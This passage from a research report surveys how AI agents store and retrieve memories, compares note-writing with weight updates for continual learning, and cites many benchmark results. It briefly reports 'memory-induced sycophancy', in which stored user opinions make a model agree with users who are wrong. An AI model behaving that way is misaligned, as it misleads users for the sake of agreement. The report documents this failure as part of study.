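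Their first agent kept its memory in prose and repeatedly summarised it, compressing 2,416 entries into 106. The summaries lost information, and the agent had no way to test what was left. It once guessed from a bar on the screen that it had a limited number of moves, filed the guess under "confirmed mechanics", and treated it as fact from then on.

In the later version, the software around the model saves every action and its result in a log. The agent reads the log by writing Python scripts, many of which simulate the game. If a script's prediction differs from the log, the agent can detect that its rule is wrong. It can repeat these checks freely because only moves in the game count against its score.

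Wu and colleagues did not compare prose and code under the same conditions, so their study does not measure how much the change of format helped. Their best run cleared all 183 levels, but it also had a strong model, Claude Opus 5, and a complete log. Their record of what the agent kept at 689 level changes, across seven runs with three models, is more informative.

The agent kept very few of its scripts. Scripts called other scripts 630 times, but only 33 of those calls were to a script from an earlier level. Most scripts had details of one level built in, such as the size of the board, and stopped working when the level changed. The agent abandoned 74% of the scripts it had written before a change of level. More of the knowledge in them survived. When the agent rewrote its simulator for the sixth level of one game, it kept five functions that encoded the rules of the game and replaced four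 that described the old level. The agent could discard scripts because it could work out their contents again from the log.

The worst mistakes came from relying on values that changed from one level to the next. In one game the controls were mirrored, and the direction that brought two markers together reversed with each new level. All three Opus 5 runs carried the old direction into level five and failed at first. In two runs, the agent then rewrote its script to take the direction as an input. On level six it tried both directions and found the right one within a few moves. In the third run, the agent only corrected the value, which was wrong again on level six. The accounts assistant could avoid the same problem by writing "look up the current limit" instead of "the limit is €10,000".

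The agent still kept some notes in ordinary text, and it never removed a claim from them. In one game it wrote that the player's piece covered two cells, later added a correction saying one cell, then went back to two. The original claim and the mistaken correction stayed in the file 65 lines apart, with neither marked as withdrawn. The agent used the log to settle such contradictions, which an assistant with only its notes could not do.

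### Training a model to write better notes

Developers can also use reinforcement learning to train a model to write notes. The model does a task and writes notes, a fresh copy attempts a later task with those notes, and the model is rewarded for the copy's success. *Prosaic Continual Learning* sketches a version in which about 89% of the later tasks are similar to the first, 10% are quite different and 1% are identical. The different tasks would teach the model to ignore notes that do not apply, and a small length penalty would keep the notes short. Its author had not tried this, but several research groups have trained models to write notes using related methods.

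The main difficulty in training a model to write notes is working out which notes helped. A long history may contain hundreds of useful facts, while a benchmark includes only a few questions about it. *Hy-Memory-30B-A3B* (2026) points out that the model gets no feedback on how it handled the other facts. A wrong answer is not very informative either, since the note may have been missing, badly worded or out of date, or the model reading the notes may have failed to find or understand it. One remedy is to reward the notes directly. *STAMP* (2026) trains agents to operate phone apps in simulated environments, where the researchers know which facts a task will require. The agent gets one reward for completing the task and another for having noted those facts.

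Tang, Liu and Sarabi (2026), in *Learning What to Remember*, calculate how much each revision adds to the notes that were already there. Their writer goes through a document in chunks of 1,024 tokens and, after each one, rewrites a set of notes that cannot exceed 256 tokens. A separate model, which stays fixed, uses the notes to extract information from the document. Let $F_{t,j}$ be this reader's score on chunk $j$ when it has the notes as they stood after revision $t$. If the document has $N$ chunks, the credit for revision $t$ is

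$$MG_t = \sum_{j=t}^{N} \left(F_{t,j} - F_{t-1,j}\right)$$

The formula compares the new notes with the previous ones on the current chunk and every later chunk, and adds up the differences. If the old notes would have scored 0.6 on a later chunk and the new ones score 0.7, the revision earns 0.1 for that chunk. Each revision also gets credit for the revisions after it, because it affects them. This scoring is possible because the later chunks are available during training, whereas in use the model has to guess what they will contain.

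Training the writer worked well on scientific papers. The reader was scored by F1, which combines the share of extracted items that are correct with the share of correct items that the reader found. With notes from the untrained writer, the reader scored 37.8 for identifying things such as methods and datasets and 15.5 for the relations between them, both slightly lower than with no notes. After training, the scores rose to 51.3 and 26.5, while the average length of the notes fell from 202 tokens to 43.

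The skill carried over only weakly when Tang and colleagues applied the same writer to website privacy policies without further training. It scored 39.2 and 22.9, against 38.4 and 21.3 for the untrained writer. The gains therefore shrank from 13.5 and 11 points to 0.8 and 1.6. Two other trained writers, MemAgent and HiMPO, did far worse on the privacy policies than the untrained one, partly because they produced repetitive or badly formatted text.

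*MemLife* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for agents that remember long videos filmed from the wearer's point of view. Training only the writer gave the best accuracy on a benchmark outside the training data, and training the reader did not consistently help on that benchmark. These experiments mostly use small models. Tang and colleagues' writer has 8 billion weights, and *Auto-Dreamer* (2026) left two earlier trained writers out of a test on web tasks because their context windows were too small. A frontier developer might get much more from the same kind of training, or find that it carries over better, but these results can't show whether that would happen.

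### Progress with newer models

Zhang and colleagues tested whether stronger models avoid the damage from rewriting by giving a general-purpose coding agent full control of its notes. The agent could inspect, revise or delete them as it worked through 400 steps of grid puzzles. They ran the agent with four models that were either newer than GPT-5.4 or from other developers, each at its highest reasoning setting.

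| Model | Accuracy without notes | Best accuracy with notes | Accuracy after 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

All four models improved at first, by as much as 22 points, so their notes contained useful lessons. All four then lost at least 10 points. Claude Sonnet 5 still finished higher than it would have without notes, GLM 5.2 finished level, and the other two finished lower. GPT-5.5 had the least to gain because it could already solve most of the puzzles unaided.

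The ARC-AGI-3 runs suggest that newer models have improved at recording when a note applies. Claude Opus 5 put 93% to 98% of its notes under a heading for a particular level, compared with 59% for the older Opus 4.7 and around half for a much smaller Qwen model. Opus 5 was also the only one of the three to reuse any script from an earlier level. But even Opus 5 left claims in its notes after finding they were false. A complete log makes up for that if the model can find the right part of it, and in the longest game the log reached 24.9 megabytes.

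## How well do language models read and use what they have stored?

Strong language models usually answer correctly when the right notes are in the context window and the question is clearly about the past. They are less reliable when they have to search a large store, or when the request gives no sign that a relevant note exists. They also sometimes use irrelevant notes.

### From a stored note to a correct payment

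Suppose the accounts assistant has saved the two-signature rule for invoices above €10,000, and a user writes, "Please pay Brandt's €14,000 bill today." The assistant has to notice that a stored rule might matter, although the user hasn't mentioned signatures or anything in the past. Next, it has to find the note among hundreds of others. Finally, it has to apply the rule correctly, asking for a second signature on this bill but not on one for €6,000.

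Many systems automate the first step by searching the store with the user's message before every reply. Others give the model a search tool and let it decide when to search. The automatic method never skips the search, but it looks for notes that resemble the message, so it may miss the note about signatures.

*Mem2ActBench* (2026) tests agents on requests that only imply what the agent needs to remember. The agent has to fill in the settings of a software tool using information from an earlier conversation. Even in the strongest systems, the most common error was failing to retrieve that information. As systems improved, a larger share of their errors came from retrieving the information but not using it.

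### Keyword, embedding and agent-driven search

Keyword search ranks notes by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. It works well when the query contains an invoice number or a supplier's name. It misses the note "Invoices above €10,000 need two signatures" if the user asks "Can I send this payment now?", because the note and the question have no words in common.

Embedding-based search tries to match meaning instead. A model turns each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers, such that texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. If $q$ is the embedding of the query and $m$ that of a note, a common measure of their similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

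$$\cos(q,m) = \frac{q \cdot m}{\lVert q \rVert\,\lVert m \rVert}$$

A value of 1 means the two lists point in the same direction, and a value near 0 means they have little in common. The system returns the $k$ notes with the highest values. This search might connect "payment" with "invoices", but it could still rank ten notes about payment dates above the one about signatures.

*Auditing Long-Term Memory Evaluation* (Chanhnourack, 2026) describes a case in which both methods failed. The question was "How many different doctors did I visit?", and the history had 45 chat sessions and about 78,000 words. The answer was three, but the evidence was in sessions where the user had mentioned individual doctors, and neither the keyword search nor the main embedding search found any of those sessions. A simpler system that read only ten sessions from an embedding search replied that there was no record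 of a doctor's visit. The full system found the relevant sessions with a wider search, then used a reranker, a model that reads the question together with each candidate, to help choose which ones to keep. The relevant sessions ranked 13th, 15th and 16th in a list of 16. This case is unusually hard, but it shows that a system can give a confident wrong answer about something it has stored.

The choice of search method can matter more than the form of the notes. Yuan, Su and Yao (2026), in *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory*, tested every combination of three kinds of notes and three kinds of search, retrieving five entries per question. They used GPT-5-mini and 1,540 questions from LoCoMo, a benchmark of long conversations.

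| What the system stored | Keyword search | Embedding search | Both, with reranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces of the original conversation | 59.2% | 77.9% | 81.1% |
| Extracted facts | 49.4% | 72.2% | 77.3% |
| Summaries of sessions | 62.7% | 70.1% | 73.3% |

Changing the search method changed accuracy by 11 to 28 points, while changing the notes changed it by 8 to 13. With the two better searches, the original conversation gave the highest accuracy, which fits the evidence in the previous section that condensing a record loses useful detail. The combined search also used GPT-5.2 to choose the best five entries, so its lead may partly come from using a second model.

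In agent-driven search, a model runs its own searches, opens files, and tries different words if it finds nothing. *LongMemEval-V2* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) compared this with conventional search on 451 questions about specialised websites, such as where a setting was or which steps a task required. The answers were in records of up to 500 earlier tasks, or about 115 million tokens. The best conventional method scored 48.5%, OpenAI's Codex coding agent scored 69.3%, and a version of Codex with extra instructions and tools for searching the records scored 72.5%.

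The coding agents searched with GPT-5.4-mini at a very high reasoning setting, while the conventional baseline used smaller models, so the gap does not come from the search method alone. The agents also took about two to three minutes per question, compared with under half a second for the baseline.

Agent-driven search has begun to appear in products. OpenAI's September 2026 model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes an experimental Codex feature that lets the model search its earlier context windows for details missing from its notes.

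### Searching while the model reasons

Many systems search once, before the model begins to reason, but the model may discover only at its fourth step that it needs something from the store. Khan and Lipizzi (2026), in *Memory in the Loop*, studied agents that can search at every step. The usual objection is delay. If memory may take up a share $\beta$ of the total time, each reasoning step takes $r$ seconds and each search takes $c$ seconds, the number of searches the agent can afford per step is

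$$f_{\max} = \frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\cdot\frac{r}{c}$$

An agent that spends 10% of its time on searches can make 0.36 searches per step, or about one every three steps, if a search over the internet takes 0.312 seconds and the rest of the step takes one second. When Khan and Lipizzi ran the store and a small embedding model on the same computer as the agent, a search took about 0.0001 seconds, which allowed around 950 searches per step.

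They then tested memory in a short conversation about planning a trip. The user stated five requirements early on and later asked the agent to list them, but the agent could see only the last four messages. Without memory tools or instructions to keep notes, four models from the GPT-5 family recalled none of the five in any run. With tools for saving and searching, they recalled 3.6 to 4.8 on average. The agents often saved the same requirement several times because they could no longer see that they had already saved it. When asked for the list, they searched only once and received eight entries, so duplicates took the place of other requirements.

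When software blocked duplicates, the averages rose to between 4.8 and 5.0 out of five with no change to the search. The problem had shown up when the agents read what they had stored, but it was caused by the duplicates they had written earlier. The test is small, and agents that repeated every requirement in each reply scored five out of five. It also doesn't test searching at every step, since the agents were told to search when the user asked for earlier information.

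In another experiment, an agent reviewed 24 security alerts, 12 of them repeats. Software checked the store before every investigation, so the model did not have to decide to search. With the fast local store, the agent never repeated an investigation. When each search was delayed by 110 milliseconds and the limit was 100 milliseconds per turn, the agent could not check the store at all and repeated 7.2 of the 12 investigations on average. The limit made this failure almost inevitable, but the successful runs show that automatic checks are useful. The accounts department's software could likewise look up the payment rules before every transfer.

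### Notes that do not belong

An automatic search that always returns the five closest notes will return five even when none is relevant. In the experiments by Yuan and colleagues, only 11% to 29% of the entries retrieved were relevant, depending on the method. GPT-5-mini performed well despite the irrelevant entries. But every question was about the stored conversation, whereas in ordinary use many requests have nothing to do with a user's notes.

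*OP-Bench* (2026) reports that memory systems retrieve notes even when they are irrelevant, and that models then give them too much weight. For example, an assistant that knows a user is vegetarian might mention it in an answer about car insurance. Stored opinions can also make a model more likely to agree with the user when the user is wrong, which researchers call memory-induced sycophancy.

Organising the notes better helps somewhat. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on PersistBench, which measures this kind of sycophancy and the leakage of notes from one area of life into another. Grouping the notes by area, instead of presenting them as one list, reduced leakage by 8.8% on average. The right amount of personalisation is partly a matter of taste, so *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) collects users'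 ratings of replies that use their memories in different ways. Developers could use such ratings to train models to leave a note out of a reply.

### Accuracy as the context window fills

A system can avoid searching by putting the whole history into the context window, but the model then has to find the relevant passage in a very long text. Models improved quickly at this during 2026. OpenAI's MRCR test hides eight similar requests in a long conversation and has the model reproduce the response to one of them. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) reports that in March, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 24.5% at one million tokens, while GPT-5.4 scored 36.6% at lengths between 512,000 and one million tokens. At those lengths, OpenAI reported 73.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 96.3% for GPT-6 Astra in September.

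Models can find a passage in a long text more easily than they can use information spread across it. *LEAPS* (2026) tests whether models can keep track of something that changes and learn a pattern from examples, using inputs of 8,000 to 512,000 tokens. The models, which included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 but not Astra, became worse at both as the input grew. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) found that GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6 handled many long inputs well, but their performance fell sharply when the tasks became harder. An assistant faces this harder kind of problem when it has to work out which of several payment rules is still in force.

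The position of a fact can affect accuracy even in much shorter texts. *General Decision Models* (2026) tested models including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 on texts of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens and found that accuracy was lowest when the evidence was near the middle.

Extra text can also lower accuracy when all the necessary facts are present. *IFCMemoryBench* (2026) tests an agent on questions about digital models of buildings. The agent answered 83.2% of the questions correctly when its context window contained every earlier message from the user, but only 44.1% when the agent's own earlier answers were added.

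Coding agents often do well with much smaller context windows. In *You don't need long context* (2026), agents regularly summarised their work to make it fit. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, GPT-5.6 Sol did at least as well as the baseline at every window size and up to 4.4 points better. Opus 4.5 beat the baseline at all but the smallest size. But fixing a bug rarely depends on something a user mentioned months ago, so these results are weak evidence about an assistant's long-term memory.

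### Scores on long-conversation tests

LongMemEval is one of the main tests of memory for past chats. Each of its 500 questions comes with its own chat history, which is about 40 to 60 sessions long in the standard version. Some questions require combining sessions or using the latest version of a fact, and for 30 of them the system should decline to answer. The best systems now get about 95% right. Chanhnourack scored 479 and 475 out of 500 in two runs with Claude Opus, and lists an earlier system, Chronos, at 478 with Opus 4.6.

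These scores suggest that developers can already build assistants that recall most facts from past chats when asked, if they combine good search with a strong model. When Chanhnourack gave the same retrieved text to different models, the number of correct answers ranged from 93 to 479, although the models also differed in their tools and other settings. The top scores are probably optimistic, because Chanhnourack developed the search system as part of a commercial product, tuned it on these 500 questions, and found no reliable gain on LoCoMo.

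Many memory tests are small enough for the whole history to fit in the context window. In the survey *Anatomy of Agentic Memory*, Jiang and colleagues put LoCoMo at about 20,000 tokens and the standard version of LongMemEval at 103,000. A larger version of LongMemEval exceeds one million. They recommend comparing each memory system with the same model when it simply reads everything:

$$\Delta = \text{Score}_{\text{memory}} - \text{Score}_{\text{full context}}$$

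A large positive $\Delta$ means that the memory system adds something. Jiang and colleagues used the benchmarks' size and structure to estimate which were at risk, but did not run this comparison. *EnSIMem* (2026) collects scores that give a rough idea of $\Delta$. On LoCoMo, a model reading the full history scored 82.5% and the memory product Mem0 scored 65.3%, so $\Delta$ was about −17 points. On LongMemEval, a model reading the full history scored 65.6% and the EnSIMem system scored 92.8%, so $\Delta$ was about +27 points. These scores come from different papers and may not reflect the same model or settings. Still, the LongMemEval result shows that a model may use a history poorly even when it fits in the context window.

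Scoring methods introduce more uncertainty. Some benchmarks count the words that an answer shares with the official one. If the official answer is "it needs two signatures", the correct answer "a colleague must also approve it" may score lower than the wrong answer "it does not need two signatures". Jiang and colleagues found that a system called SimpleMem beat another, A-Mem, on shared words but lost clearly when a language model judged the answers. Judges are not perfectly consistent. When Chanhnourack had the same judge mark one set of answers again, it changed three verdicts, enough to reorder the top of the ranking.

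LongMemEval also gives every question a separate history. *Fortunate Recall* (2026) notes that LoCoMo does too, so neither tests what happens to a single store that grows for months. *Ground Truth First* (2026) comes closer with a test that covers nine weeks. Over short periods, reading the full history matched or beat the best memory system. At nine weeks, one judge scored the memory system higher, by 93.2% to 88.9%, but another scored the full history higher, by 272 correct answers to 260. The memory system read about half as many tokens per question. Because LongMemEval's questions are directly about past chats, it hardly tests whether an assistant would notice during other work that it needed a note.

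### How small errors add up

An assistant that is usually right about single facts can still fail often at tasks that depend on several. The following figures are an illustration, not measurements, and assume that errors are independent, meaning that one error makes another neither more nor less likely. Suppose the assistant writes a fact correctly 95% of the time, finds it 90% of the time and uses it correctly 90% of the time. The chance of success for one fact, and for a task that needs five, is

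$$0.95 \times 0.90 \times 0.90 \approx 0.77, \qquad (0.95 \times 0.90 \times 0.90)^5 \approx 0.27$$

Perfect writing would raise the chance of completing the five-fact task only to about 35%, and perfect finding to about 46%. To complete the task 90% of the time, the assistant would need to succeed at each step about 99.3% of the time.

Real errors are often not independent. In the question about doctors, the same searches missed all three sessions. If failures cluster like this, they affect fewer tasks, so the five-fact success rate could be as high as 77%. Facts can also compete for space, as they did in the trip-planning test, which could push the rate below 27%.

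### Finding the faulty step

Researchers can find which step caused a wrong answer by replacing one step's output with a correct version and rerunning the later steps. If correcting the notes fixes the answer, the error was in writing them. If the notes were already correct and the answer improves only when researchers give them directly to the model, the error was in the search. If the answer is still wrong when the model is given the correct notes, the model failed to use them.

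*MemDoctor* (Jiang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to an assistant that remembers text and pictures, and traced 394 of its 467 failures to a source. Search caused 34% of these, writing 18%, updating 10%, and the final answer the remaining 38%. The assistant's model was small (4 billion weights), so the proportions may differ for frontier models.

The researchers also planted errors in correct notes to see how far each error would spread. Because any change to the notes can alter later replies by chance, they made a harmless edit in a parallel run for comparison and also asked the same questions again. Of the 267 answers that became wrong, 209 became right again when they restored the missing fact. Another 55, about a fifth, changed by chance or also became wrong after the harmless edit, so they were not due to the planted errors.

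Wu, Ji and colleagues tested reading separately by giving models the records that contained the answer. GPT-5.4-mini answered 65.3% of questions correctly when it received the complete records, and 86.3% when it received only the relevant parts with some notes. With more reasoning and the ability to inspect the records as files, it reached 89.7%. It never scored above 52% on questions about recurring traps in a website, which an experienced colleague would warn a newcomer about. Better search alone would therefore not have made this model reliable on such questions.

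A less direct method is to have a language model classify each failure. Yuan and colleagues did this and attributed failures on 11% to 46% of all questions to search, and on only 4% to 8% to misuse of relevant notes. But they also counted a failure as one of search when the stored notes lacked the necessary detail, so the way the notes were written caused some of those failures. Errors in search and writing can be hard to separate. In an example from *MemFail* (2026), a user said that Amara writes to her old teacher only when she is in her hometown. The system retrieved a note that she does so "only during certain visits to places", and the model answered "maybe" when it should have answered no. *MemFail* attributes the error to search because the missing detail was elsewhere in the store, but a more precise note would also have prevented it.

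With good search and a strong model, most of the remaining errors arise after retrieval. The system that Chanhnourack tested retrieved all the necessary sessions for 462 of LongMemEval's 470 answerable questions, but its best run had 21 wrong answers. Incomplete retrieval can explain at most eight of those, so at least 13 must have come from the model's reading, the judge or a faulty answer key. Chanhnourack tried to remove such errors by having a verifier check each draft answer. The verifier corrected three wrong answers, but in a control test it also changed 11 of 58 correct answers to wrong ones.

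## Can external memory replace updates to the weights?

External memory can replace weight updates when the lesson is something a model can look up and follow, such as a payment rule. There is much less evidence that it can do so when the lesson is a skill or an unfamiliar set of ideas. If notes can hold everything an assistant needs to learn, the main obstacle to continual learning may be the errors in writing and reading them described in the last two sections. Otherwise, even an assistant with flawless notes would eventually stop improving.

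### The case for notes

*Prosaic Continual Learning* separates two things people want from a model that learns on the job. One is information about the job, which notes can supply. The other is greater intelligence, meaning the ability to do more with the same information. The essay accepts that greater intelligence has to wait for the next model, which inherits the old model's notes. The accounts assistant would learn from its notes how the firm works, and become better at reasoning when the developer released a better model. The essay compares this to human adults, who keep gaining knowledge and skills even as their ability to solve unfamiliar problems declines.

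The notes don't have to last forever, only until a better model can take them over and shorten them. Suppose the context window holds one million tokens, a task needs up to 500,000 of them, and the assistant does ten tasks a day. If each task adds 1,000 tokens of notes that must always be in the window, the space runs out after

$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000 - 500{,}000}{10 \times 1{,}000} = 50 \text{ days}$$

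These numbers are made up. According to the essay, they are pessimistic because most notes could point to longer documents on disk. With 100 tokens per task, the space would last 500 days.

The essay also argues that if the time between releases shrank from 50 days to an hour, and the notes kept getting denser, the result would work just like continual weight updates. But the new model learns about the firm only through the notes, so this argument assumes the point in dispute, which is whether notes can convey the lessons. A commenter on the essay suggests publishing one's notes online, where developers will collect them as training data. That would get the lessons into the weights of later models, but few firms would publish their payment procedures.

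### How much experience fits in a window

If notes lose too much, an assistant could instead keep a record of the work itself in its context window. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI trends, calculated how much would fit, assuming two screenshots per second at 250 tokens each, or 500 tokens per second.

| Size of context window | Screen recording it can hold |
|---|---|
| 1 million tokens | About half an hour |
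| 10 million tokens | About six hours |
| 10 billion tokens | About eight months, day and night |

Text takes up far less space. Epoch AI estimates that an office worker reads about 30,000 tokens a day and thinks another 60,000 or so, if thoughts run at the speed of speech. Rounding the total up to 100,000 a day gives about 36 million a year. A one-million-token window would hold ten days of this, and the accounts assistant's first six months would need about 18 million tokens.

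Epoch AI estimated that context windows were growing 30-fold each year. At that rate, a window of one million tokens would reach 36 million in just over a year and 10 billion in less than three. Leading models have not kept up this pace. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, had a window of one million tokens, and so did Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026. Models have become much better at finding things in a window that size, as the previous section described, but the window holds no more experience than before. Cost is one reason windows have not grown faster. Google tested a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro with ten million tokens but decided not to release it because it was too expensive to run.

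Keeping what a model learns in its context window takes a lot of memory. While a model reads, it stores intermediate results for every token in a key-value cache, or KV cache, so that it doesn't have to compute them again. According to *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, this cache grows by 320 kilobytes per token in Llama 3 70B, an openly available model from Meta. A million tokens would take up about 320 gigabytes, more than twice as much as the model's weights. In training, the same model read 15 trillion tokens, and its 70 billion weights, at 16 bits each, amount to only 0.075 bits per token. The context window thus uses about 35 million times as much storage per token as the weights do. Newer designs store less per token, and the essay considers architecture unlikely to be the main bottleneck. But it concludes that a cache that grows with every day of work cannot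 permanently store what a model learns.

### Skills that are hard to write down

In his essay, Patel also argues that storing less is an advantage. People do not remember each working day in full detail. They keep a few insights and a general feel for the job, and Patel claims that this compression lets them apply their experience to new situations. Notes compress experience too, but he doubts that anyone can build a skill by passing notes. He gives the example of a saxophone class in which each student tries the instrument once, writes down what went wrong, and hands the notes to the next beginner.

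Epoch AI agrees that a written summary loses much of how people do a task. It suggests that a model could spend idle time working out how new information connects with old, or store its experience as a learned KV cache, a block of numbers that the model reads directly in place of text. *Position* (Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues, 2026) compares ways to store memories. Text is quick to add, easy to delete and unlikely to disturb other memories, but it generalises poorly to new situations. A neural network that stores many memories in the same weights generalises better, but new memories can damage old ones, and removing a single memory is difficult. Learned caches and similar formats fall in between. They can capture some of the structure of past experience, but they usually work only with the model that made them, so they are harder to transfer to a new model than a text file.

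The saxophone analogy is less convincing for work done on a computer, because an agent can store some skills as programs. The agents that played ARC-AGI-3 wrote simulators of games they had never seen, and in one run an agent cleared every level with its weights fixed. The accounts assistant could likewise write a program to catch duplicate invoices, but it would have more trouble writing down how to tell when a supplier's explanation for a late credit note sounds wrong.

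Some AI safety researchers doubt that any text can give a model with fixed weights a deep understanding of new ideas. They imagine training a language model on data with all linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices, removed, and then putting linear algebra textbooks in its context window. To understand eigenvectors, the model must first understand matrix multiplication, and before that, matrices. The researchers argue that this chain has too many steps to complete in the fixed number of layers that produce each token, and that the model has to start again with every token because its weights have not changed. A student who studied the same books for months would already be familiar with matrices when she reached eigenvectors, because her brain would have changed as she learned.

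Other researchers reply that a model can write down what it has worked out and read it back, which lets it continue a chain of reasoning over thousands of tokens. Training could also teach it to write explanations that it can easily use. The sceptics answer that these explanations are still only text to read, like more pages of a textbook. Neither side offers a direct test, so the sceptics' argument remains a prediction. If they are right, the limit matters more for original research than for an accounts department. A model already knows what an invoice is, and most of what it has to learn at a new firm is familiar ideas in a new arrangement.

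### What frontier models gain from their own history

The most direct way to measure the value of memory is to run the same model with and without its past experience. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) does this with several leading models of early 2026. It has six series of related tasks, each with something hidden to learn. In one, the model answers 40 questions about a database with cryptic column names, where some prices are in cents and others in dollars. The model can run up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher for using fewer. Halfway through, the benchmark renames the tables and changes the format of some data, so part of what the model has learned is now wrong.

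If $\bar r^{\,sf}$ is a system's average score when it keeps its history, $\bar r^{\,sl}$ its average when it starts each task afresh, and $r_{max}$ the highest possible score, the gain from experience is

$$\hat g = \frac{\bar r^{\,sf} - \bar r^{\,sl}}{r_{max} - \bar r^{\,sl}}$$

A system that scores 0.40 without its history and 0.55 with it, out of a possible 1, has a gain of 25%, because the history raised its score by a quarter of the distance to a perfect score. The table gives the gains for two models, with 95% confidence intervals where available.

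| What the system keeps | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Its full history, in the context window | 25.4% ± 3.6 | 20.1% ± 9.1 |
| A history that a coding agent shortens as it grows (Claude Code or Codex) | 23.9% ± 5.7 | 14.6% |
| Facts that Mem0 extracts and retrieves | – | 20.2% ± 5.9 |
| Notes that the model writes and updates | 18.2% ± 3.4 | 7.8% ± 3.0 |
| A playbook maintained with ACE | – | 8.6% ± 2.5 |

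Every system did better with its history than without it, so models with fixed weights do learn from experience. Keeping the full history usually worked at least as well as a dedicated memory system, which fits the earlier evidence that rewriting notes loses useful detail. ACE was the most expensive option, at $62.80 per run compared with $18.40 for GPT-5.4 with its full history. Mem0, however, matched the full history at about the same cost.

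Gains varied widely between tasks. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 gained 65.1% on forecasting sales and 43.6% on the database questions. With its full history in context, the same model gained almost nothing at poker, at adapting to a codebase, or at predicting disease outbreaks from a series of studies. Experts had confirmed that the disease task contained a pattern to learn, but the models seem to have followed misleading correlations. More capable models did not necessarily learn more from experience. Claude Opus 4.7 gained 19.5% with its full history, less than the cheaper Sonnet 4.6, while Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 6.2% and the smaller Gemini 3 Flash gained 16.4%.

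Asawa and colleagues also examined how models performed after the environment changed. GPT-5.4 with its full history showed almost no benefit on the first task after a change, so most of its gain came from repeated practice under the same conditions. Sonnet 4.6 carried lessons across changes best when it wrote notes, though its total gain was lower with them. Writing a lesson down may therefore help a model identify what stays true but make it slower to adapt to what is new.

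The tests included no system that updates its weights, so these gains do not show how much better such a system would have done. A gain of 25% also does not mean that the model learned a quarter of what there was to learn, since even a perfect learner might not reach the maximum score. Each series has only tens of tasks, and keeping everything in context is easier over 40 questions than over six months of invoices.

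### Notes and weight updates in the same test

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) does compare the two approaches directly. It tests eight methods, mostly on one small model, Qwen3-8B:

- GEPA and ACE leave the weights alone and improve the text that goes into the context window. GEPA rewrites the model's instructions after examining its mistakes, and ACE edits a playbook.
- SFT and SDFT train the weights on example answers. SDFT also pulls the model towards its own earlier behaviour, to limit forgetting.
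- GRPO and SDPO train the weights on the model's own attempts, favouring the better ones.
- Cartridges compresses documents into a learned KV cache, and In-place TTT makes temporary weight changes for each input.

Each method goes through a series of learning stages and is tested on all of them after each one. The paper measures forgetting as the average change in accuracy on the earlier stages, from just after the method learned each one to the end of the series. For example, a model that scored 60% on a stage just after learning it and 45% at the end would have a change of −15 points for that stage. A negative average means that the model has forgotten some of what it learned.

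In one series, the model learned to use software tools, then to answer questions about company finances, and then about biology. GEPA improved the finance results by almost 40% but lost nearly all of that gain after the biology stage. SDFT, which updates the weights, was the only method that finished at or above its starting level in all three subjects. GEPA lost its finance lessons because it had to carry a single set of instructions from stage to stage. A product could keep the finance instructions in their own file and load them for finance questions. It would then depend on choosing the right file to read, rather than on how much text can store.

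Another series used facts that changed in Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026. In the first version of the test, many of the "changes" were only formatting edits. On that version, GEPA seemed to learn the changed facts best, and SDFT seemed to do serious damage to unchanged facts, on which its score fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. In a cleaned-up version, SDFT no longer did this damage, and most methods did no better on the changed facts than the original model. Only SDPO and GRPO, the two methods that learn from the model's own attempts, improved. Both reached about 0.22 in the last stage, compared with 0.17 for the original model in SDPO's case. None of the eight methods looked up the current article, which is how an assistant with a search tool would normally deal with a changed fact.

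Weight updates look most useful when the lesson is a weak pattern spread over many examples. The model read companies' annual reports from 2015 to 2020, one year at a time, and predicted whether each share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days. A single report gives little evidence about this, so there is no obvious rule to write down. GEPA and ACE became worse at predicting later years, and GEPA's instructions filled up with generic advice about financial analysis. SDFT's accuracy on later years rose from around 50% to about 62%. However, each year's test had only 50 reports, so a 12-point improvement on one year's test means six more correct predictions. GRPO also trains the weights, but it did badly here because wrong answers often earned rewards by chance.

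An ACE playbook and supervised training both helped models complete chains of actions in a simulated Gmail, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to a message. The playbook raised a 32-billion-weight model's success on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. Training on successful examples from a stronger model raised Qwen3-8B from zero to 40.0%. The two approaches used different models and lessons, so the figures do not show which is better. On ten-step chains, the trained model succeeded only 6.7% of the time.

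*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* concludes that prompt-based methods are not enough in most of these situations. The results are weaker evidence for frontier models because the experiments used a small model, which is probably worse at following a long set of instructions, and this puts prompt-based methods at a disadvantage. Training was also short, at about 16 steps per stage, so the results may not show what weight-based methods can do with more training.

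### Knowing a fact and being able to use it

Training a lesson into the weights does not guarantee that the model can use it. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes training Qwen3 models on twenty facts, one after another, and distinguishes reciting a fact from using it to answer unseen questions. With every training method, the models were better able to use a fact after training on varied examples than after training on the same wording repeatedly. Users who correct an assistant usually explain the rule only once, so a person or a program would have to write the varied examples.

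*Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* introduces ImprintBench, which tests whether a system can put new information to use, whether it stores that information in its weights or retrieves it from outside. The questions come from news events, changes to open-source software and users' changing personal histories, and the benchmark can generate new ones as the world changes. They cover six abilities, here with examples from the accounts department:

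| Ability | Example |
|---|---|
| Acquisition | Knowing that large invoices need two signatures |
| Temporal update | Using the new limit of €15,000 instead of €10,000 |
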